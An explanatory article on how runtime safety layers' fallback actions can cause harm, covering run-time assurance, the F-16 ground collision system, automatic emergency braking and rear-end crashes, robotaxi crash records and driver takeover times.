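# When the backup action is the hazard: harm caused by the interventions of runtime safety layers

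## What is a runtime safety layer, and how can its backup action cause harm?

A runtime safety layer is a component that monitors an automated system while it operates and can replace the system's action with a backup action when danger seems near. Examples include automatic emergency braking in a car, the circuit that stops a factory robot when a person steps into its path, and the program that halts an AI agent before it deletes a company's files. Engineers add such layers because they often cannot verify the main system in advance, particularly when it contains a neural network, but they can verify a small component whose only task is to prevent a few specified kinds of accident. However, the backup action carries risks of its own. For example, when a car brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the driver behind may not stop in time.

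The layer has three parts. A monitor observes the system's state and proposed action. A switching rule uses the monitor's readings to decide whether the proposed action goes through. If it does not, the layer substitutes a fallback action. The moment of intervention is called the trigger, and the replacement of the proposed action is called the override. Fallback actions vary a good deal. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of runtime checks on robots and vehicles by the head of a company in that field, lists a safe stop, a modified version of the proposed action, a switch to a backup controller and escalation to a human.

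In Or's worked example of how an intervention begins, a warehouse robot drives down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. It travels 0.30 metres in the 0.25 seconds its sensors and controls take to react. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared takes another 0.45 metres, and the designer adds a margin of 0.20 metres, so the robot needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. Something blocks its view, and the monitor can confirm only 0.80 metres. The switching rule therefore rejects the next drive command, whatever confidence the planning software assigns to it, and the layer can brake instead. The calculation covers only the floor ahead, so a forklift following close behind would not change the result.

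Once the robot has stopped, the safety layer needs a rule for when the planner may drive again. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of layer. An unlatched layer returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched layer keeps control until a separate release condition holds: a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has looked into the problem.

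### Run-time assurance

Control engineers call the general design run-time assurance. A primary controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine, while a backup controller is on standby. Engineers trust the backup, usually because it is simple enough to verify. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends to the perception software of autonomous systems. Much of the design's appeal is economic, since engineers can update the primary controller, or make it far more complex, without repeating the safety verification. They can do this because the safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works.

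The argument depends on the layer switching to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues picture a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It still satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A car with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop under full braking, so at distance *d* from the wall the backup works as long as *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, calls the set of states where the backup works the recovery region, and its boundary the switching condition. Since real controllers act in discrete steps, designers commonly shrink the region by a margin for how far the state can move in one step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

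Before each step, the layer computes where the proposed action would take the machine. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the layer lets the action through. Otherwise, it runs the backup from the present state, which works because the layer checked one step earlier that the backup could keep the machine safe from that state. It follows that if the machine starts inside the region where the backup can keep it safe, it stays inside, whatever the primary controller proposes.

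Designers can compute the region beforehand, or the layer can simulate the backup's path at every step and check that it avoids danger and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Simulation suits complicated machines better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

The safety guarantee assumes that the backup is safe from every state in which the layer invokes it. This assumption can fail in ordinary ways. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the switch execute correctly, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary controller. The guarantee is also derived from a mathematical model of the machine, and it no longer holds if the real machine differs enough from that model.

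In the proof, "safe" means that the machine respects the constraints the designer wrote down. The model of the car and the wall has one constraint, that the car must not touch the wall, and full braking satisfies it. The model does not include a second car ten metres behind, so the backup still counts as safe if that car hits the first one. Hobbs and colleagues use the term innocuity for the further requirement that the chosen action should have no unacceptable effect on the larger system, such as violating a secondary safety constraint. They also concede that designers can rarely write down every constraint.

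Designers who draw the recovery region very cautiously restrict the primary controller. Its freedom depends on how tightly the certified region fits, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) observe in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If the region is too small, the layer intervenes when nothing is wrong, and each such intervention runs the fallback action, with whatever risk that carries, for no gain in safety.

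### The F-16 ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a run-time assurance system whose primary controller is a human pilot. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out under high g-forces. The US Air Force tried warnings first, but Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six warning systems had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots who got warnings too early learned to ignore them or switched them off.

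*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how such a system decides when to take over. On each computing cycle, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre now, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. It also scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. When the predicted path touches the profile, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It therefore intervenes when the manoeuvre is about to be too late to avoid the ground.

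In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while cockpit warnings and the instructor's radio calls had no effect. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives different altitudes but the same sequence of events in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account, and adds that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe trajectory.

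*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that it looks odd to put collisions last. Griffin and colleagues explain that the system therefore goes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. It starts no recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, at too low a speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. If it stayed active with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

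Inactivity is an attractive default because it leaves the pilot in roughly the same position as in an F-16 without the system. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. Such a pilot is worse off than one without the system when it does not intervene.

The system also deliberately acts very late. To decide how late, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. From these flights, the developers concluded that pilots would regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just clear the ground. Burns said that her team set the system to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that moment. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a pilot who has not is very probably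 in trouble.

This leaves a thin margin for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path. The developers accepted that because they were more worried about false recoveries. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would end its protection. When the backup action does little harm, missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, while a false alarm only means that somebody has to take the stairs.

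### Five routes to harm

An intervention can cause harm in five ways. The F-16 programme encountered some of these. The driver, the level crossing and the database below are illustrations.

1. The layer intervenes although no harm would have followed, which makes it a false trigger. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the technology, warns that constant unneeded recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot. A trigger can be false even with a mountain straight ahead, if the pilot was about to turn away. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts premature activations as nuisances alongside outright false alarms.

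2. The trigger is correct, but the fallback action moves the danger to someone else. The F-16's pull-up could carry the aircraft into another one, as Burns told Air Force Magazine, and so the companion system against midair collisions has nine manoeuvres to choose from. In the list of requirements that Hobbs and colleagues give, the recovery must not harm "pilot, aircraft, or components", a wording that omits everybody else in the sky.

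3. Control passes to a party who is not ready for it, such as a driver who looks up from a book to find that the car has stopped steering. Auto GCAS ends its recovery once the aircraft will clear the terrain, which is a condition on the flight path and says nothing about the pilot. In the 2016 case the student regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull-up himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the company that helped to develop the system.

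4. The machine stops in a bad place or at a bad moment. A driverless car might halt on a level crossing. The simplest models invite this mistake, because they treat any standstill short of the obstacle as a safe end state. Hobbs and colleagues write more carefully of vehicles coming to rest in a safe location, but then the designer, or the vehicle, has to know which locations are safe.

5. The layer cuts a task off between steps that belong together. Suppose that a software agent has moved half of a firm's customer records to a new database when a monitor halts it: neither database is now complete. Physical tasks can have the same structure. Hobbs and colleagues describe an interlock monitor, which watches for conditions in which a backup manoeuvre would itself be unsafe, for instance while one robot is attached to another and a rapid movement could damage either.

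Weighing these harms against the accidents that a layer prevents requires comparing what happens with the layer to what would have happened without it. Averted harm would have happened without the layer but does not happen with it, as when the unconscious student survived. Induced harm happens only with the layer, for example if a false recovery disorients a pilot who was in no danger and the pilot crashes. Unresolved harm happens with or without the layer, for example if a pilot flies into the ground on landing, where Auto GCAS stays inactive by design.

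If an F-16 avoids an otherwise certain crash but hits another aircraft as it pulls out, the harm also counts as unresolved, because the comparison covers the whole event and someone would have been harmed with or without the intervention. The people in the second aircraft might well object to that label, since they were in no danger before the intervention. Under these definitions, an intervention can induce harm only after a false trigger, so how the fallback action behaves in harmless situations matters as much as how it behaves in emergencies.

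Published accounts of Auto GCAS mostly record averted harm. Lockheed Martin credits the system with 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 11 pilots and 10 aircraft up to a save in July 2020. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy for the unconscious student but harder for the first pilot on the list, who, according to Air Force Magazine, was alert enough to pull 7 g himself during the recovery. A count of saves also leaves out any harm the system causes. The nearest evidence on that comes from flight tests. Shapiro reports that the system flew 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but it does not establish how often the system would startle or endanger a pilot in ordinary service.

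## When does emergency braking cause a crash from behind?

Emergency braking causes a crash from behind when the car behind needs more road to stop than the gap between the cars plus the braking car's stopping distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph), one 30 metres behind the other. The first car's automatic brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared, and it stops after about 39 metres. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 37.5 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes another 44.6 metres, so the second car needs about 82 metres to stop but has only 69, the 30-metre gap plus the first car's 39 metres. It is still moving at roughly 13.5 metres per second (30 mph) when it hits the first car, which has only just stopped.

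If the first car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, it takes 78 metres to stop, and the cars never come closer than about 19 metres. In this example, the second driver can stop in time if the first car brakes at less than about 6 metres per second squared.

More generally, two cars that start at the same speed *v* avoid a collision here if the gap is at least *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*, where *t* is the second driver's reaction time, *b* the second car's deceleration and *a* the first car's. With full braking, the second driver would need to be about 43 metres, or 1.7 seconds, behind. The safety layer controls only the last term, which shrinks as the layer brakes harder, so the second driver needs more room.

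Whether the second car hits the first also depends heavily on reaction time. If the second car had automatic brakes that responded in half a second, it would stop in 57 metres and miss the first car. Any response faster than about one second would prevent the crash. But the second car would also have stopped hard, so a third car could hit it. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026), an engineering paper on emergency braking in traffic, describes how delays add up along a line of human drivers, so that the first follower may stop in time while a car further back does not.

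Whether the hard braking was justified depends on what was ahead. If a stationary obstacle is more than 52 metres away, the first car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, stop before reaching it and still leave the second car enough room to stop. If the obstacle is closer than 39 metres, even full braking cannot prevent a collision with it, though it lowers the impact speed. Between those distances, the first car can stop before the obstacle only by braking so hard that the second car hits the first car from behind.

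The crash from behind is induced harm if there is no obstacle, but counts as unresolved harm if there is one, because the first car would otherwise have driven into it. Unresolved harm covers different cases. Emergency braking may have replaced a collision at 25 metres per second with one at 13.5, which is an improvement. Or the obstacle may have been 60 metres away, in which case gentler braking would have prevented both collisions.

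Designers have mostly focused on preventing collisions with the vehicle in front. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) argues that existing automatic braking and adaptive cruise control are vulnerable to chain reactions at high speed because they typically consider only that vehicle. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020), which simulates a human driver following a car that brakes automatically, similarly criticises a braking test for checking only for forward collisions. One exception is *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021), which also considers the risk of a collision with a vehicle behind.

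### What crash records show

The calculation shows that such crashes are possible, but not how often they happen. The best-known evidence on their frequency is a US study, Cicchino (2017), *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, which compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. Cicchino compared cars that had forward collision warning, alone or combined with automatic braking, with cars of the same models sold without the optional system. She also examined a low-speed braking system on two Volvo models, which worked at up to 19 mph and braked without warning the driver. Because this system was standard equipment, she compared those Volvos with similar cars of other makes.

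Warning plus automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead, but raised by 20% the rate at which other vehicles hit them from behind. The other two systems lowered both rates. The last column below shows each system's combined effect on two crashes, one of each type, assuming the two types start out equally common.

| System | Hitting the car ahead | Hit from behind | Two crashes become |
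|---|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | −27% | −13% | 1.60 |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | −43% | −12% | 1.45 |
| Warning plus automatic braking | −50% | +20% | 1.70 |

For the combined system, the sum is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so a 50% reduction in one type of crash becomes a 15% reduction in the two types together. Assuming equal numbers of each type is reasonable for the whole fleet, because every two-car rear-end crash has one car in each role, but it may not hold for a particular model or driver. By this count, the system would have no net benefit if crashes from behind were originally two and a half times as common as crashes into the car ahead.

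The count also gives every crash equal weight, regardless of severity. Cicchino found that the combined system cut front-end strikes with injuries by 56%, slightly more than it cut front-end strikes overall. Counting injuries instead could therefore give a better result than 1.7, or a worse one if the additional crashes from behind hurt many people.

Speed may partly explain why one braking system raised the rate of crashes from behind while another lowered it. A system that works at higher speeds can make a car stop abruptly on a fast road. At 19 mph, with the same following time and reaction time, the calculation still has the second car hitting the first, but at about 6.7 metres per second rather than 13.5. Drivers are less likely to report a gentler collision to the police, which could explain why the low-speed system caused no visible increase in the rate. It does not explain why the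 rate fell by 12%.

The fall might have a mechanical cause. A car that hits the vehicle ahead stops more abruptly than any brakes could stop it, so preventing that collision gives the driver behind more room. A warning could also help if it leads the car's driver to brake earlier and more gently. Or the fall may have nothing to do with the brakes, since the Volvos differed from the comparison cars in make and probably in who drove them.

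The comparisons for the other two systems are closer because they involve the same models with and without the option, but the buyers still chose the option. Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert*, warns that such buyers may differ from other drivers in ways her statistical controls miss. For example, they may drive more miles in an insured year, which would give other drivers more chances to hit them. But higher mileage would also raise the rate of front-end strikes, so if it explains the 20% increase, the true reduction in front-end strikes must be larger than 50%.

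The most informative contrast in Cicchino's results is between warning alone and warning plus braking. Compared with cars of the same models without the option, cars with the warning alone were struck from behind 13% less often, while cars with warning plus braking were struck 20% more often. The main difference between the two systems is that one operates the brakes, which suggests that automatic braking caused at least part of the increase. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the cars came from partly different manufacturers. Honda and Fiat Chrysler supplied cars with the warning alone, Acura and Subaru supplied cars with warning plus braking, and Mercedes-Benz and Volvo appear in both groups.

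A replication would settle more than further argument about one dataset, but recent studies have examined other questions. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) tabulates evaluations of driver assistance systems published over two decades. None of the listed results is a separate rate for other vehicles hitting the equipped car from behind. Even the entry for Cicchino's 2017 study gives only the results for front-end strikes. Her General Motors study found 43% fewer front-end strikes and did not examine how often equipped cars were hit from behind.

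The largest evaluation so far, reported in MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), has the same focus and covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes grew from 46% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% for those of 2021–2023. Anowar and colleagues list these figures as reductions in striking the vehicle ahead. Braking systems meant for pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside cars by only 9%, so they have less benefit to offset any harm from being struck from behind.

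The gap in the evidence exists partly because researchers did not expect an effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body that published Cicchino's work, left out crashes in which the equipped car was only struck from behind when it did an earlier analysis. Its news release on that analysis, *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, explained that front crash prevention was not supposed to prevent those crashes. Some studies use such crashes as the baseline, as *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) does for pickup trucks. This would overstate the system's benefit if its braking makes those crashes more common.

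Anowar and colleagues analyzed 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas between 2023 and 2025. They found no association between forward-looking systems, such as automatic braking, on either car and injury to either driver. Because their sample contains only crashes, it provides evidence about how badly a crash from behind hurts people, but not about whether automatic braking makes such crashes more frequent.

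Red-light cameras are a rough parallel because they also make cars stop suddenly in front of other cars. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, a systematic review, pooled 16 studies and found 19% more rear-end crashes (95% confidence interval 9% to 31%). The similarity to Cicchino's 20% is probably a coincidence, but the review supports the claim that a safety measure can increase crashes from behind by causing abrupt stops.

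The parallel with red light cameras also gives some reason for optimism. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) argues that these rear-end crashes will become less common as automatic braking spreads, because more of the cars behind will brake in time. Anowar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and Cicchino that found 36% fewer rear-end crashes at junctions with traffic lights when the following car had automatic braking. Few cars had it in 2010–2014, but nearly all new ones do now. The 20% increase is therefore probably smaller today, though nobody appears to have measured it.

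### False braking

Crash statistics mix correct triggers with false ones. Defect investigations are better evidence on false triggers, because the investigator looks at why the vehicle braked.

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Zoox, a robotaxi developer. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), which opened the case, describes two incidents in which a Toyota Highlander fitted with Zoox's driving system braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Both happened in daylight, in conditions Zoox had designed the system for, and caused minor injuries.

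NHTSA then asked Zoox for data on every hard-braking event above certain thresholds, including a rate of deceleration. The closing document, NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concludes that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. Three caused injury. One did not meet the threshold for mandatory crash reporting, so it would not have appeared in the usual public data.

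Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, after updating all 258 affected vehicles. The company acknowledged that the software might react too cautiously and brake harder than necessary, or brake because it had "incorrectly anticipated a collision." According to NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), this could happen when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist rapidly approaches the vehicle from behind.

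Braking is close to the worst response to a motorcyclist approaching from behind. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second and a motorcyclist 25 metres behind it is travelling at 20. If neither changes speed, the rider has about 3.1 seconds before contact, which is enough time to brake or change lane. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rider has 1.7 seconds. A rider who needs 1.5 seconds to react then has only 0.2 seconds to brake or change lane. The software apparently detected a real risk of collision with the motorcycle, but its fallback action made that collision more likely.

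The documents attribute the problem to Zoox's driving software as a whole, without distinguishing a safety monitor from the planner. The case is therefore good evidence of how unnecessary braking affects the people behind, but weaker evidence about safety layers specifically. The four collisions also can't be converted into a rate without a mileage figure.

Truck drivers also complain about automatic braking. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked automatically with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Truckers have told regulators that shadows from an overpass, or guardrails on a curve, can set off the brakes. The investigation was still active when NHTSA postponed its braking standard for new cars to September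 2031.

Eighteen complaints show that the problem exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. Drivers do not report every false activation, and some activations they report as false may have been responses to real obstacles they did not notice. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that a loaded tanker, with liquid moving around inside it, stops quite differently from a trailer full of paper towels. A safety layer that relies on one model of how the truck brakes may therefore start braking too early for one load and too late for another.

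### Robotaxis struck from behind

Robotaxi operators must report crashes in far more detail than ordinary drivers, so their records should help to separate abrupt braking from ordinary stops. In a large share of robotaxi crashes, another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) already showed this pattern. It covers 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions, and another vehicle struck the Waymo in all but one. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo was stopped or slowing gradually for a traffic signal or traffic ahead, as any driver would.

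If a robotaxi rarely hits anything, most of its crashes will be caused by other people, so the share of its crashes that come from behind reveals little about its braking. The rate of these crashes per mile is more useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same areas, excluding motorways. It counted only Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymos ran into the car ahead at 0.09 times the human rate, and other vehicles ran into them from behind at 0.60 times the human rate.

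This is evidence against the idea that robotaxis brake so erratically that other drivers keep hitting them, but it is not conclusive. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so it is consistent with no difference. The figure also excludes collisions with motorcyclists and cyclists, because Teoh and colleagues counted those separately even when the rider hit the back of the car. A rear-end rate calculated this way would omit all four Zoox collisions.

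Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all US robotaxi operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Jang noted that abrupt braking could explain part of this imbalance by causing robotaxis to be hit more often. To check, he compared how often the vehicle was stationary in rear-end crashes, which was 52% for robotaxis and 65% for human drivers, and concluded that the data showed no sign of such an effect.

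That check is weaker than it looks, because a car that brakes hard may be hit while it is still slowing down and would then count as moving. If robotaxis braked abruptly more often than people do, a lower stationary share could result. A higher share would not have settled the question either. In the example at the start of this section, the first car stops about a hundredth of a second before the collision, so a crash report would probably list it as stopped. To identify abrupt braking, researchers need the deceleration in the seconds before impact.

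For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read individual reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
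| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

In 29 of the 48 cases, the Waymo was standing still for an everyday reason. Abrupt braking may have contributed to some of the other 19, though the Waymo may simply have been moving more slowly than the vehicle behind it. Understanding AI found only a couple of cases of possible phantom braking, or braking for something that isn't there. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a potential emergency vehicle, which may not have existed. In a crash the journalist listed separately, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and a vehicle hit it from behind.

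Waymo wrote these reports itself and has little reason to disclose that its cars braked unnecessarily. Even so, two or three cases out of roughly 50 suggest that false braking causes a small minority of the serious crashes from behind. Crashes from behind can be fatal when the following vehicle is a motorcycle. In one, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died.

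### Braking later or more gently

To reduce crashes from behind, an engineer can delay braking until the layer has higher confidence, or limit how hard it brakes. Both changes make the vehicle more likely to hit whatever is in front of it. Teoh and colleagues name the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, as one of two that were enough to shut down a robotaxi programme. The designers of the F-16 system could let it trigger very late because an alert pilot would already have pulled up, but a driverless car has nobody on board to brake earlier.

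The example from the start of this section shows the drawback of each choice. The two cars are again 30 metres apart and travelling at 25 metres per second, but now a pedestrian stands in the road 40 metres ahead of the first car. Full-force braking is a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and half-force braking is 4.

| Braking policy | Pedestrian 40 m ahead | Driver 30 m behind |
|---|---|---|
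| Full force at once | Car stops about 1 m short | Hits the car at 13.5 m/s |
| Wait 1 s, then full force | Car hits at 19.6 m/s | Hits the car at 13.5 m/s |
| Half force for 1 s, then full | Car hits at 13.0 m/s | Hits the car at 4.7 m/s |
| Half force throughout | Car hits at 17.5 m/s | No contact |

Delaying emergency braking by a second does not give the driver behind more time to react, because the brake lights come on only when braking starts. The same collision happens further down the road. The delay helps only if the safety layer discovers during that second that there was no danger. Otherwise, it just shortens the time available for braking.

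Braking in stages helps the driver behind. The brake lights come on at once, and the car loses some speed while the second driver starts to react. However, staged braking increases the stopping distance by 11.5 metres, from 39.1 to 50.6. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, it is much worse than full braking because it replaces a collision between two cars with one at almost the same speed between a car and the pedestrian. Full braking is not perfectly safe for the pedestrian either, because the impact from behind may push the stopped car forward. With an obstacle 55 metres away, staged braking is clearly better.

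The designer can recover the lost distance by braking earlier. At 25 metres per second, the car covers 11.5 metres in slightly less than half a second. If the layer triggers about 0.55 seconds sooner and holds half force for 1.2 seconds, the car stops where full braking would have stopped it and the second driver just avoids it. But the layer must then predict the danger from further away, with worse information, so it will be wrong more often. Whether more frequent but milder false triggers are preferable depends on the rule for when to intervene, which a later section covers.

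A false trigger need not cause a crash, even at full braking force, if the layer releases the brakes soon enough. If the first car brakes fully for one second, then detects that the road is clear and continues at its reduced speed, the second car gets no closer than about 17 metres. In this example, the layer has a little over two seconds to release the brakes before a collision becomes unavoidable. A latched brake that holds until the vehicle stops would therefore turn a harmless error into a crash. A truck that brakes for a shadow and stops completely in its lane has behaved this way.

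Many cars already use a form of staging in which the driver gets the first chance to respond. The General Motors system in Cicchino's 2018 study shows an amber light when the car follows too closely, and flashes a red one with beeps or seat vibrations when a crash is imminent. It brakes only if the driver has not responded. Braking this late often cannot prevent the collision, but it still reduces the damage. Anowar and colleagues cite a 2012 simulation by Kusano and Gabler of 1,396 real rear-end crashes, in which such systems prevented at most 8% of the crashes but reduced the number of belted drivers with moderate or worse injuries by 29% to 50%.

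A layer with rear-facing sensors could choose between these policies case by case, braking at full force when the road behind is empty and in stages when a follower is close and the obstacle is far enough away. This would remove much of the conflict, but not when both the obstacle and the follower are close. It would also create more opportunities for software errors. Zoox's vehicles, for example, have braked unnecessarily when a motorcyclist approached from behind.

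## What goes wrong when the safety layer hands control to a human?

Unlike a safety layer that brakes, one that hands over control relies on a person to find and carry out the safe action, and that person may be reading a tablet or sitting in an office miles away. People can take over well when they have time and can see what is going on. With only a few seconds' notice, they often react late or too violently, and the handover can then be more dangerous than leaving the automation in charge.

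The car's level of automation determines how ready the person must be to take over. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the US rule on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, uses the car industry's standard levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always pay attention to the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver must be ready to resume control whenever it sends a takeover request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no such driver within its permitted area, though the company running it may employ remote staff to help when it gets stuck.

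### From the request to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet in a Level 3 car at 70 mph (about 31 metres per second) when a warning tone sounds. The driver has to notice the tone, look up, and work out what is ahead and who is alongside, then choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet back to the controls, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence. The stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking at the road.

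Takeover time usually means the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It leaves out the last stage, in which the driver regains stable control, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into an occupied lane still has a short takeover time.

Each stage can add delay. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments and found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual signal. Holding a device added 1.3 seconds, presumably because the driver had to put it down. Nearby traffic added half a second, which fits the idea that a busier scene takes longer to understand. Drivers who had closed their eyes needed 1.2 seconds more than alert ones. The device result is the firmest, because the others come from five or fewer studies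 each.

### Takeover time

Across 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels 85 metres in that time. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and urgency explains much of the variation. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or the experimenters had told drivers to react as fast as they could, and 3.95 seconds when no collision was in prospect. A long takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver saw no reason to hurry.

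Designers can't rely on the average takeover time, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the fastest would have travelled about 60 metres before taking control and the slowest about 800. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for the whole range.

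The pooled figures don't show this range because each is an average over a group. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same analysis, warn that individual times could have been much longer. Takeover times also varied more in conditions with a longer mean, with a correlation of 0.82 between mean and standard deviation. So a change that slows drivers on average, such as letting them hold a phone, probably slows the slowest drivers most.

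These experiments are about a decade old, and only five of the 129 used a real car. Drivers in a simulator expect something to happen. They took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and in the Southampton experiment requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who has commuted for months without a takeover request could be considerably slower. But a simulated crash can't injure anyone, so participants may have felt less pressure to react than they would on a road. The analysis also doesn't cover drowsiness, which the original studies rarely recorded.

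### Driving after the takeover

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how drivers use the time they get to take over. In a BMW simulator, company employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The car in front then swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a tone signalled the driver to take over. Half of these drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. Another group drove the whole route manually and met the same obstacle without the tone.

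Drivers given less time to take over acted sooner. Those who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds in the five-second group and 3.10 seconds in the seven-second group. Both groups manoeuvred more sharply than people who had been driving all along. Accelerations from braking and steering averaged 6.8 metres per second squared in the five-second condition, against 2.9 for the manual drivers, and 5.7 against 1.8 in the seven-second condition. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped completely when they had no need to, or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

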